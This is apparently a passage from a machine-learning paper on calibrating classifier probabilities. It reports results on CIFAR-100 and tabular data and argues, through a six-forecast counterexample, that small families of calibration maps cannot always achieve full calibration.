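| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 are about 3%, well outside the 95% intervals of ±0.008 or less. The Brier score there barely changed, from 0.367 to 0.366 for ResNet-18. On tabular data, the advantage became clear only for datasets with at least 10,000 cases, of which about 1,600 were held out. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, since even one fitted parameter can overfit a small sample.

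### Can a few parameters give full calibration?

One objection to all these methods is that their families of maps are too small to contain the one that full calibration requires. For example, a correction that uses the whole vector would lower the log loss of the six forecasts obtained by permuting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but every method in this section would leave all six unchanged, even with unlimited held-out data.

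We can see why by taking the logarithms of the probabilities as the raw scores. The errors in three of the forecasts are the negatives of those in the other three, and within each set of three the score of any class takes the same three values, log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2. The errors therefore cancel in the slope of the loss for every entry of W and b. Because the fit is convex, the original forecasts are already at the minimum, even for matrix scaling with its 12 parameters. The products of two scores also take the same values in both sets, so the quadratic map, with 39 parameters, doesn't improve the forecasts either. The isotonic methods depend only on how often a class occurs given its own probability, or given its rank and the running total, and those frequencies are already right.

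Replacing each of the six forecasts with its observed frequencies would solve the problem, but only because these forecasts repeat. A real classifier's forecasts almost never do, so a fully flexible map has to estimate frequencies from cases with nearby forecasts, which are scarce when there are many classes. If it used a kernel estimate with too narrow a bandwidth, each estimated frequency would match the label of the nearest other case, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The correction would then replace cautious forecasts with near-certain ones, many of them wrong.

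The experiments support both the objection and this reply to it. Larger families did better when there were many held-out cases per class or a penalty that grew with K, and much worse otherwise. A developer can choose between maps by fitting each to part of the held-out data and comparing their proper losses on the rest. The map with the lowest loss may still not be fully calibrated. On the six forecasts, every method here would do only as well as leaving the probabilities unchanged.
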